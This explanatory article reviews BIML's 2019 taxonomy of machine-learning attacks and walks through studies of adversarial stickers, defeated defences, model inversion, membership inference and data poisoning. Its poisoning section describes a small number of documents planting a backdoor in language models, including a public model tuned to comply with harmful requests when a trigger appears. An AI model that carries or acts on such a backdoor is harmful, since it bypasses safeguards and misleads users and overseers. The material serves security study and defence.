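# BIML's 2019 article "Security Engineering for Machine Learning" and its taxonomy of attacks

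## What BIML published in 2019 and what it argued

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) is a small non-profit research group in Virginia that works on the security of machine learning (ML), which is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. According to BIML's own list of results, the group published a taxonomy of known attacks on ML in May 2019 and a four-page article in the magazine *IEEE Computer* that August. In the article, *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019) argued that engineers should address security while designing and building an ML system, and sorted the known attacks into six categories to help them do so.

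Gary McGraw studied neural networks as a doctoral student in the 1980s and 1990s, then spent 23 years at the software security firm Cigital and its buyer, Synopsys. With John Viega he wrote *Building Secure Software*, an early book on writing programs that resist attack. He left Synopsys in January 2019 and founded BIML the same month with three associates, according to The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*. One co-founder, Harold Figueroa, had directed machine intelligence research for a security company. The group began by reading recent papers to see what had changed in thirty years. McGraw recalled in McGraw and Farrow (2024), *Interview with Gary McGraw*, that they decided the people building deep neural networks knew nothing about security and that somebody had to write something down.

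McGraw, Richie Bonett, Figueroa and Victor Shepardson wrote the article. It covers three lines of work: the taxonomy, a hypothesis about how ML systems encode what they take in, and a plan for an architectural risk analysis. This analysis, which BIML completed in January 2020, is a design-level review of what could go wrong within and between the parts of a system. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, supported the three lines of work with $150,000.

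### The parts of an ML system, and who can see them

McGraw gave The Parallax the example of a bank that uses ML to decide on loans, which has all the parts relevant here. The training data are records of past customers, showing their incomes, their debts and whether they repaid. A learning algorithm uses these records to adjust a large set of numbers, called parameters, until calculations with them reproduce the known results reasonably well. The model consists of the finished parameters and the structure that uses them. Its input is a new applicant's details, and its output is the loan decision. The ML system consists of all of this and the surrounding code.

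In a slide deck also titled *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, McGraw (2022) contrasted machine learning with ordinary programming. To find triangles, a programmer tells the computer to look for three intersecting line segments. In machine learning, the engineer supplies several triangles and hopes the model solves the problem in a reasonable way.

Attackers differ in how much of a system they can see. A white-box system has open code and public training data, while a black-box system only lets an outsider send inputs and read outputs. Most real systems fall between the two. A company may train an open-source model on private data, or it may keep its model secret but build it on top of a public one, a shortcut known as transfer learning. In the second case, an attacker can study the public model before interacting with the secret one.

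### The argument for starting with the design

McGraw and colleagues start with how organisations were adopting ML. They credit much of the technology's recent progress to faster processors and larger data sets, and say it was spreading quickly, partly because of hype, among people who often understood it poorly. They worry about the risk of such haphazard adoption.

According to the article, most existing research involved either attacking particular ML systems while they were running or working on operational security, which means protecting an existing system, for instance by guarding the integrity of its data. Engineers can't learn from either how to build the next system. A successful attack on the bank's model proves that the model has a weakness, but it may not reveal which decision let the attacker in, such as where the bank got its records, how it encoded an income, or how much it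 discloses on its website about each refusal. Operational protection starts after the engineers have made those decisions. So somebody has to analyse the design itself and make its tradeoffs explicit, both for the ML system and for any larger product that contains it.

The authors "encourage these lines of inquiry" in attack research, and their taxonomy depends on such work, since its purpose is to give designers real data on how attackers go after working systems. The article implies, more than it states outright, that this research is insufficient. McGraw was blunter in the interview, where he called the attack literature important but said it "really doesn't get to the design aspect". The criticism was sharpest in January 2020, when McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) wrote in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* that the attention to adversarial examples (inputs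 that an attacker alters, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output) might be "swamping out other important ML risks". Even so, they called these attacks very much real and put them first in their list of the top ten risks.

### Papernot's principles

The article singles out one earlier work for criticism, a keynote that Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain gave in October 2018. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) took ten principles for secure computer systems that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder drew up in the 1970s and worked out what each could mean for ML.

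Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse a request unless it has grounds to permit it. Papernot therefore suggests that a model in use withhold low-confidence predictions. For a model that keeps learning from new data, he suggests training a candidate on each new batch, comparing it with the current model on separate data, and discarding the batch if performance shifts too much. An attacker could still corrupt the model, but only gradually. Under least privilege, each part of a system should get only the access it needs, so he proposes cutting a system off from its training data once training ends. Under open design, security should not depend on secrecy. He argues that hiding a model gains its owner little, because an insider may leak it and outsiders can often build a working substitute from its outputs.

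McGraw and colleagues found the paper too operational, and wrote that it "does not go far enough into ML design to satisfy our goals". The criticism is fair for much of the paper, since confidence thresholds, input screening and audit logs are all added around an existing model.

Other parts of the paper fit the description badly. Papernot describes a medical insurer's model with three possible answers: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. If it receives the records of a patient who is nearsighted, it must still choose one of the three, because the designers gave it no way to turn away an input that belongs to none of them. He traces the fault to a standard choice of output function and training objective, which makes it a design flaw by anyone's definition. He also holds up differential privacy as the kind of guarantee that ML security should aim for. Let M be a learning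 algorithm, let d and d′ be two data sets that differ in a single record, and let S be any set of possible results. Then M is differentially private if

Pr(M(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(d′) ∈ S).

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can tell from the result whether a given person's record was in the data. Engineers obtain this guarantee by choosing a suitable learning algorithm, long before the system has any users. Papernot does not provide an inventory of the components of a typical ML system and the risks in each, which BIML had set out to write. BIML wrote it in 2020, included ten security principles of its own, and acknowledged that it was following him.

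### A hypothesis about representation

BIML's hypothesis about representation shows most clearly how much further it wanted to go into design. Representation is the form in which a system encodes its inputs, both before learning and inside the model. Engineers normally test a model on data that they drew from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. A good score shows that the model has not merely memorised its examples, but it does not guarantee that the model will perform well on other kinds of data, which an attacker can look for.

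McGraw and colleagues suggest two remedies. Engineers can score how typical each piece of data is, during training and afterwards, to notice when the model is extrapolating. They can also remove variation irrelevant to the task before the model learns it. The authors compare this second remedy with a known problem in numerical mathematics. Software that sharpens a blurred photograph has to invert the blurring, which involves dividing components of the image by numbers called singular values. When a singular value is close to zero, the division magnifies any noise in that component, so careful programmers damp or drop those components. The authors report no experiment in which either remedy stopped an attack, and they call the whole idea a working hypothesis.

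### The comparison with 1990s software

McGraw told The Parallax that people who built ML systems without thinking about security reminded him of the software world in the early 1990s. The 2020 risk analysis contains the full comparison. In the early days of software security, hackers exposed a bug, the press covered it breathlessly, and programmers fixed the bug. Finding and fixing so many bugs felt like progress. This routine became known as "penetrate and patch", a phrase that does not appear in the 2019 article. After some years, people in the field concluded that the underlying problem was bad software and that engineers had to learn to build it better. McGraw and colleagues saw the same routine beginning with attacks on ML.

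Some evidence supports the lesson they draw from that history. In July 2001 the CodeRed worm spread through Microsoft's web server by exploiting an error in a single line of code. The following January Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs. That effort grew into its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for catching flaws before software reaches customers. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the number of known vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005. They worked at Microsoft, and a before-and-after count cannot separate the new practices from everything else that changed between versions, though those other changes would have to be large to explain a 91% fall.

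A learned model is harder to repair than conventional software. An engineer could fix the faulty line that CodeRed exploited and ship the correction, but no single line in the bank's model decides whom to refuse. Training also works each customer's record into the model's parameters. If a former customer asks the bank to delete hers, McGraw and colleagues note that removing it means retraining the model without it, which is expensive and often infeasible. Repairs are also harder to check. Software testers commonly measure how many lines of a program their tests have run. Papernot points out that a single prediction by a neural network will probably run every line of its code, so this is a poor measure of how much of the learned behaviour the tests have reached. Some repairs are still easy, and the bank can change overnight how much its website discloses.

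If patches are slow, costly and hard to check, avoiding a flaw in the first place is worth more in ML than it was in web servers. But programmers in 2001 knew how to write code without the error that CodeRed exploited, while ML designers had no comparable way to prevent most of the attacks in BIML's taxonomy. Papernot observes that many of the weaknesses come from the learning methods themselves, which assume that a model will meet the same kind of data in use as in training. McGraw said in 2019 that the attack papers left open how to fix these systems, "or if they're even fixable". The analogy with web servers is therefore a good reason to examine an ML system's design, but a much weaker reason to expect that a secure design exists.

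### What organisations were doing

Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of ML models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. They report in their introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. In their detailed findings they count 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that did not answer the question satisfactorily. Both counts come to nearly nine in ten. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on ML, and many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow were already secure against them.

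The interviewers also asked which single attack would hurt the organisation most. Of the 29 answers, one more than the number of organisations, ten were poisoning, which means tampering with training data, and two were adversarial examples. This slightly supports BIML's complaint that research attention no longer matched practical risk.

The sample was not representative. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, ten were in cybersecurity, most were based in the United States or Europe, and none was a startup. Such a group was probably better prepared than average, so the study may well make the practice of the time look better than it was.

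Later surveys are hard to compare with it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) was modelled on the 28 interviews but reached only 12 professionals. Larger surveys cover AI tools in general. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The British government's figures are much lower. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses. Of those that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for its risks, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no such plans. The choice of respondents probably explains much of the gap, since the Forum polled senior leaders around the world, while more than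 half of the British businesses had fewer than ten employees. Awareness has clearly grown since 2020, but neither survey shows how many organisations analyse the design of the ML systems they build, which is what BIML called for.

### Six categories of attack

The taxonomy was BIML's first contribution to that kind of analysis. It sorts attacks by type and target. Manipulation attacks change what the system does, and extraction attacks draw secret information out of it. Either type can target the input, the training data or the model. BIML included only attacks on ML algorithms, not attacks on the software frameworks and hardware underneath. It also didn't sort attacks by how much the attacker can see, although this often determines which attacks are worth trying. For example, an attacker doesn't need to steal a model that its owner has published.

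The table gives the six categories, with the bank's loan system as the illustration.

| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Input | **Input manipulation:** an applicant adjusts the details of an application until the model wrongly approves it | **Input extraction:** someone who sees the bank's decision works out the applicant's private details |
| Training data | **Training data manipulation:** a fraudster plants false repayment records before the bank trains its model | **Training data extraction:** an outsider questions the model to learn about past customers |
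| Model | **Model manipulation:** a supplier gives the bank a ready-made model with hidden behaviour | **Model extraction:** a competitor copies the model by collecting its answers |

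## Three attacks that change what a system does

### Input: a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign

McGraw and colleagues call input manipulation by far the most common attack in the literature, and their first example is a misclassified stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and an image classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign. They chose road signs because someone can alter what a car's camera sees without access to the car's software.

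The team trained two classifiers to sort images of road signs by type. One learned 17 common American signs and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The other learned German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and reached 95.7%. The attack was white-box, so the team could use each classifier's parameters to design the stickers.

Attacks on digital images often change every pixel by an amount too small to see. That fails on a real sign, because a camera may not pick up such faint changes, the background keeps shifting, and printers cannot reproduce every colour. The team therefore searched for the change δ that gives the smallest value of

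λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*).

M is a mask that confines the change to chosen patches of the sign. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets its weight. NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the colours are hard to print. In the last term, each xᵢ is a photograph of the sign from a different distance or angle, and Tᵢ shifts and turns the stickers to match it. f is the classifier's output, and J measures how far that output is from y*, the label the attacker wants. Because the search averages over many photographs, a single set of stickers works from many positions.

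To decide where to put the stickers, the team first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes. This showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then repeated the search with patches in those places, shaped like graffiti so that passers-by would ignore them.

The team photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. They also filmed it with a smartphone on a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The American classifier labelled the unaltered sign correctly every time. The table shows how often each altered sign received the wrong label the team had chosen.

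| Change to the sign | Classifier | Still photographs | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers reading "LOVE" and "HATE" | American signs | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Withholding low-confidence predictions, as Papernot suggested, would have helped in some of these cases. With the abstract stickers, the American classifier's confidence in the wrong label ranged from 37% to 79%, so a strict threshold would have caught every error. But the German classifier's confidence was above 85% in ten of the twelve errors the attack was meant to cause.

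No vehicle acted on the results, although The Parallax quotes McGraw describing the algorithm as part of an autonomous vehicle. The researchers also cropped the images by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With rougher crops, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, and both classifiers gave a wrong label in at least 90% of cases. The team had built both classifiers itself, but that matters less because a single sticker made Inception-v3, a standard classifier from outside the team, label a microwave as a phone in 90% of tests. The experiment is good evidence that stickers can defeat a classifier under realistic viewing conditions. It is much weaker evidence that a car would drive through the junction, because a car has to find the sign before classifying it and would probably combine many frames.

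### The representation hypothesis

McGraw and colleagues attribute the large effect of a few stickers to the way models encode images. A raw image contains much variation that is irrelevant to the task. The model learns some of it anyway, and this variation becomes entangled with useful information in its internal representation. An attacker can then change the model's answer by altering something people would dismiss as noise.

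To put numbers on their comparison with deblurring, suppose blurring multiplies one component of a photograph by a singular value of 0.01, and the camera then adds noise of 0.01. Software that reverses the blur divides by 0.01, which restores the component to its original size but also increases the noise to 1, which may be as large as the component itself. For a component with a singular value of 0.5, the same noise would grow only to 0.02, so only the first component needs damping.

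McGraw and colleagues propose two remedies: anomaly detection, which scores how typical data is, and input transformation, which removes irrelevant variation. They speculate that input transformation evolved in human hearing and vision, which respond to only a limited band of frequencies.

Other researchers had already tried defences much like these, with poor results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and defeated six completely and one partly. Their paper appeared eighteen months before BIML's article, which does not mention it.

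An attacker normally finds an adversarial example by following the gradient, a calculation of which small changes to the input would most increase the model's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless without removing the underlying weakness. Some cleaned up the image first, for example by compressing it or by replacing small patches with patches from other images. This cleanup changes the image only slightly, so Athalye and colleagues ran it as usual but calculated the gradient as if the cleanup had done nothing. Where a defence made random changes, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Their attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0% against the strongest of these input transformations.

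Defences based on how typical an input is did little better. One moved each image towards more probable images before classifying it, on the theory that adversarial examples are improbable. The attack cut its accuracy to 9%. A detector that measured the distance between an input and its neighbours missed adversarial examples that the model classified with high confidence, even when the attacker had not tried to evade it. Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial examples among the images that a generative model of handwritten digits could produce. These images were typical by that model's standard, which counts against BIML's proposal.

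Adversarial training, in which engineers generate attacks during training and teach the model to classify them correctly, held up best of the defences. It kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 256, which is far from secure. But adversarial training changes what the model learns, so its partial success fits better with BIML's wider argument for working on the design than with putting a filter in front of a finished model.

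A more basic difficulty is that the variation attackers exploit may be relevant to the task. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any measurement f(x) of an image x. Let the correct label y be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker adds to each image whichever small change δ makes y·f(x + δ) smallest. Features that are useful but not robust help the model classify ordinary images but can mislead it under attack.

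To test whether models rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an existing model put it in a randomly chosen category, then labelled the image with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", so the whole collection appeared mislabelled to a person. They trained a new model only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they replaced each category with a fixed wrong one, so the features a person could see were always paired with the wrong label. A model trained on those images still scored 43.7%.

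The small alterations must carry real information about what cats and dogs look like in photographs, because noise alone could not produce these scores. People may miss this information because human eyesight is not sharp enough, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). The deblurring comparison fails here because the features that Ilyas and colleagues isolated are reliable until somebody attacks, so removing them can reduce accuracy. A component with a tiny singular value is unreliable even without an attack, and dropping it does little harm.

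Another of their experiments supports BIML, however. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained model used, and ordinary training on these images produced a model that resisted attacks much better. Removing the right variation works, but they needed a robust model to identify it. They also acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes, since another researcher had constructed some that did not exploit useful features.

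More recent work supports BIML's idea of entanglement. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied how neural networks pack more features into a representation than it has dimensions. These features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. The interference is usually negligible, but if an attacker activates 50 features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps a target feature by 0.1, the target rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

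Gorton and Lewis studied small artificial networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units. They found that more packing generally made a network more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced the packing. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, which again lowered their indirect estimate of the packing. BIML was probably right that representation matters, but neither of its proposed defences has much evidence behind it.

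### Training data: Tay and the systems that keep learning

The article's most famous example of training data manipulation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016. McGraw and colleagues wrote in 2019 that internet trolls had turned Tay into a bigot through a successful data manipulation attack. In their 2020 risk analysis, they wrote instead that Tay learned to converse from raw Twitter content, that its output became racist, xenophobic and sexist, and that Microsoft shut it down. There they present the case as an example of damage to the public's view of ML, mention no attackers, and leave it out of their examples of data manipulation.

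Neither account explains how the messages affected Tay, and the right label depends on that. If Tay learned from hostile users and then produced abuse in conversations with other people, the users had manipulated its training data. If they only got it to reply offensively to their own messages, they had manipulated its input, which would not have required Tay to learn anything. The 2019 label is plausible, but BIML gives no evidence to settle the question.

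The difficulty arises with any online system, meaning one that keeps learning while in use, because each input may also become training data. In 2020, McGraw and colleagues distinguished the two attacks by which behaviour changes. Input manipulation affects how the system responds to the malicious input itself, while data manipulation affects how it responds to later inputs. Suppose the bank's loan model keeps learning from new applications. An applicant who adjusts an application until the model approves it has manipulated an input. If the model learns from that application and starts to approve other bad risks, the applicant has also manipulated the training data.

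Screening an application may stop a single bad loan, but it does not undo what the model has learned from earlier applications. To undo that, McGraw and colleagues recommend periodically resetting an online system to a known state, which limits how long an attacker has to manipulate it. They rank manipulation of online systems third among their top ten risks, partly because an attacker can do it slowly enough to escape notice.

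### How few documents can poison a language model

Most large language models do not learn continuously from their users, but they train on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In 2020, BIML advised considering what fraction of the training data an attacker could control. Researchers studying language models made a similar assumption, and one earlier experiment used a share of 0.1%. If the fraction is what matters, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more of it.

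Souly, Rando and colleagues found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. They aimed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present, which in this case was writing gibberish.

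A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest standard model and 0.00016% for the largest. To reach 0.1% of the largest model's text, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the team continued training an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German.

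This makes the fraction a less reliable measure of safety, including where BIML's advice uses it. A company that doubles its training data does not halve its risk, and may increase it by collecting data from more places that an attacker can reach.

The experiment is not a complete attack on a commercial model. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and the team did not test whether these backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that attackers' main obstacle has always been getting their text into the training set at all, not the number of documents, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

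### Model: a published model with hidden behaviour

In the third kind of manipulation, the attacker supplies the model. McGraw and colleagues found few examples in the literature in 2019, but thought the category deserved attention because so many engineers were building on other people's published models. In his interview with The Parallax, McGraw presented the idea as BIML's own ("We thought of a new attack") and described an open-source system that would do its task very well but also do something unexpected. He had not yet seen one in practice.

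Researchers at New York University had described and built this attack two years earlier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In their scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model or downloads a ready-made one, then checks its accuracy on private test data before accepting it. The attacker therefore needs a model that does well on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only on inputs with a trigger. BIML's 2020 risk analysis cites the paper as its reference for backdoors.

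The customer usually specifies the model's structure and would notice if the attacker took the easier route of adding a second network to detect the trigger. The attacker therefore has to train one network to do both the task and the detection. Gu and colleagues did this by adding copies of training images with the trigger inserted and a false label attached. In a first test on handwritten digits, a small mark in the corner made the model classify each digit as the next one up in more than 99% of marked images. Its error rate on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a model trained without the attack.

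They then backdoored models that classified American road signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the models classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor, so a customer's tests would probably have missed the backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

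The result resembles Eykholt's, but Gu's team could use any sticker because it had trained the model to respond to the one it chose. Eykholt's team had to calculate stickers that would exploit the weaknesses of a model it had not tampered with.

Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored American model, kept the layers that detect shapes, and retrained the rest on clean images of Swedish signs, as a customer might. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A model retrained from one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, causing general errors instead of one chosen mistake. The researchers then found the units in the American model that responded to the trigger and multiplied the parameters feeding into them by 20. After the same retraining, accuracy was 68.3%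 on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger.

BadNets fits two of BIML's categories. Gu and colleagues created the backdoor by poisoning training data, which is training data manipulation, but the victim receives a tampered model, which is model manipulation. Multiplying the parameters by 20 is only model manipulation, since it involved no data. Who controlled the training matters to a designer, because a company that trains its own model can inspect the data for poison, while one that downloads a finished model often cannot. BIML's anomaly detection would also be of little use to a company that downloads its model, because it may have no training data to compare inputs against.

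Gu and colleagues also checked how easily a tampered model could reach users. They looked at the 39 models listed in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public collection of ready-made models. Twenty-two of the linked listings had no hash, a short code calculated from a file that lets users check whether it has changed. One popular model's hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on the listing mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that an innocent update had caused it. They recommended that collections require digital signatures. These would stop a stranger from swapping the file, but a dishonest publisher could still sign a backdoored model.

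In the 2025 poisoning study, Souly and colleagues showed that the technique also works on a modern public model. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which anyone can download, and trained it further on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The altered model refused harmful requests as usual, but complied when a trigger followed the request. It scored about as well on standard ability tests as a model given the same training without the poison. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This was a laboratory demonstration, and the team did not release the altered model. But anyone who redistributes a public model could do the same, and a buyer who tested only its usefulness and its refusals would have no reason to suspect it.

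## Three attacks that extract secrets

### Input: a gene inferred from a drug dose

In input extraction, an attacker who knows a system's output tries to work out the input behind it. McGraw and colleagues give the examples of inferring details of a medical record from a drug dose and producing a recognisable picture of a face from a face-recognition model.

Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots. Too low a dose can lead to a stroke, and too high a dose to uncontrolled bleeding. The right amount can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers have built models that calculate a dose from a patient's genes, age, weight and other details. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use such a model to work backwards from a patient's dose to their genes.

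They trained a simple dosing model on the records of 2,644 patients. Their attacker can use the model and knows a patient's actual dose and some background, such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker also has statistics that medical studies often publish, including how common each characteristic is and how large the model's errors tend to be. For each possible gene variant, the attacker lists every complete record x that contains the variant and agrees with the known facts, then adds up

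π(y, f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d)

over all those records. Here f(x) is the dose the model recommends for record x, y is the patient's actual dose, and π(y, f(x)) is the probability of an actual dose y when the model recommends f(x). The p terms measure how common each of the d characteristics in the record is. The attacker chooses the variant with the highest total. Suppose the model recommends 20 mg a week for a patient with one variant and 35 mg for the same patient with another. If the patient takes 22 mg, the first variant is the better guess unless it is very rare.

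VKORC1 has three possible combinations, and always guessing the most common one would be right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, only five percentage points less than a model trained specifically to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than always guessing the most common combination, which was right 75% of the time. A model therefore leaks more about a secret input when its output follows that input more closely.

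In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues doubt that anyone can prevent this kind of inference. If warfarin doses depend on a gene, anyone who knows the relationship can apply it to any patient, including people who weren't in the training data. The warfarin results mostly support them. The attack was only three points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients, so most of its 22-point gain came from the general relationship between the gene and the dose.

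Fredrikson and colleagues also tested differential privacy, the guarantee that Papernot recommended. With ε at 1 or below, the attack did little better than guessing. But the noise that provides the guarantee also made the doses worse. In simulated clinical trials, ε values of 5 or below raised the risk of death or other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times that of standard practice, in which every patient starts on the same dose. No setting they tried gave both useful doses and adequate privacy. BIML wanted designers to make this kind of tradeoff explicit. For such cases, though, the researchers suggested restricting who can use the model, an operational measure.

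### A face that belongs in another category

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart carried out the face attack in 2015. Their model had learned to recognise 40 people, and for any picture it returned the probability that the picture showed each of them. The attacker has a person's name but no photograph, and searches for the picture that gets the highest probability for that name. The search resembles the one for an adversarial example, except that the attacker has no original picture to stay close to.

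It works best when the attacker has the model's parameters. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that, with black-box access, the attack needed about 20,600 queries to produce one recognisable face. That would take 24 minutes at the response time the original team assumed.

By BIML's own definitions, this attack is training data extraction, though BIML lists it as input extraction. The attacker chose every input, so there was no secret photograph among them to extract, and the result was a likeness of someone whose pictures were in the training data. The warfarin attack fits input extraction much better, because the attacker uses a patient's dose to recover a detail about that patient that the model takes as an input.

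The likeness is not a copy of a training photograph either. When Shokri and colleagues tried the method on a model that sorted pictures into categories such as dogs and trucks, people could not recognise the results. At best, an image vaguely resembled the average of its category. The face attack probably worked because each category held pictures of only one person, so even an average looked like that person.

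The confusion comes partly from vocabulary. McGraw and colleagues give "model inversion" as another name for both input extraction and training data extraction. For training data extraction, they cite the paper by Shokri and colleagues, which warns readers not to confuse its attack with model inversion. Later papers still define the term differently. *The Secret Revealer*, which extended the technique from simple models to deep neural networks, defines it as inferring information about training data. The definition in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* covers both training data and sensitive attributes.

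The useful distinction for a designer is whose secret is at risk. Someone whose face a model has learned would have been safe if the owner had left their pictures out of training, but a warfarin patient gains little from being left out, because the model can learn the same relationship from other people. The distinction also applies to language models, where reconstructing a user's private prompt from the model's reply extracts an input, while getting the model to recite a document it trained on extracts training data.

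### Training data: was this record used?

Shokri and colleagues studied an attack called membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether a model was trained on it. The answer can be sensitive even though the attack reveals nothing about the record's contents. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, anyone whose record was in the training data has the disease.

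Models often behave differently on examples they trained on, for instance by giving more confident answers. An attacker doesn't know in advance what this difference looks like in the target, so Shokri and colleagues learned it from several "shadow models". They trained these on data similar to the target's, using the same commercial service that had built the target. They then ran each shadow model on its training records and an equal number of new ones. Because they had chosen the training data, they could label each output "in" or "out". They trained another model to tell the two kinds of output apart, and applied it to the target's outputs.

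The attack's main targets were models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shoppers' purchase records to sort shoppers into 100 styles. Half of the records in each test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the median style, 94% of the records that the attack labeled as training data were correctly labeled for Google's model, and 74% for Amazon's.

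The table shows how results varied across models that Google's service trained. The last column gives the share of records marked "in" that really were training records, across all categories.

| Task | Model's accuracy on training data | Model's accuracy on new data | Attack's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers, 2 styles | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shoppers, 10 styles | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
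| Shoppers, 50 styles | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Shoppers, 100 styles | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital patients, 100 procedures | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Income above or below $50,000 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |

The attack worked best on models that did much better on their training data than on new data, a fault called overfitting. McGraw and colleagues ranked overfitting eighth among their top ten risks in 2020 and warned that overfit models are particularly easy to attack. Overfitting is not the only cause of leakage, since one of Amazon's shopping models was more overfit than Google's but leaked less. Models with more categories also give the attacker more numbers to work with.

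Engineers can address overfitting during training. On the hospital data, Shokri and colleagues tried a standard penalty on large parameters, which discourages a model from memorising its examples. A moderate penalty cut the attack's accuracy from 83% to 66% and made the model itself slightly more accurate. Hiding the probabilities and returning only the most likely procedure cut the attack's accuracy to 73%. On the shopper data, returning only the most likely label worked better than a moderate penalty, cutting the attack's accuracy from 92% to 66%, compared with 77% for the penalty. These results support BIML's case for working on the design, but protection can make a model less accurate. A much stronger penalty stopped the attack almost completely on both data sets but reduced the hospital model's accuracy from 55% to 35%.

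The attack doesn't require real data for the shadow models. Shokri and colleagues also generated artificial shopping records by starting with random purchases and keeping the changes that made Google's model more confident. With these records, the attack's precision was still about 90%, but it found only about half of the training records. Each artificial record took 156 queries on average, or roughly 4.7 million queries for the 30,000 they generated. A service that monitors its customers might notice that many queries.

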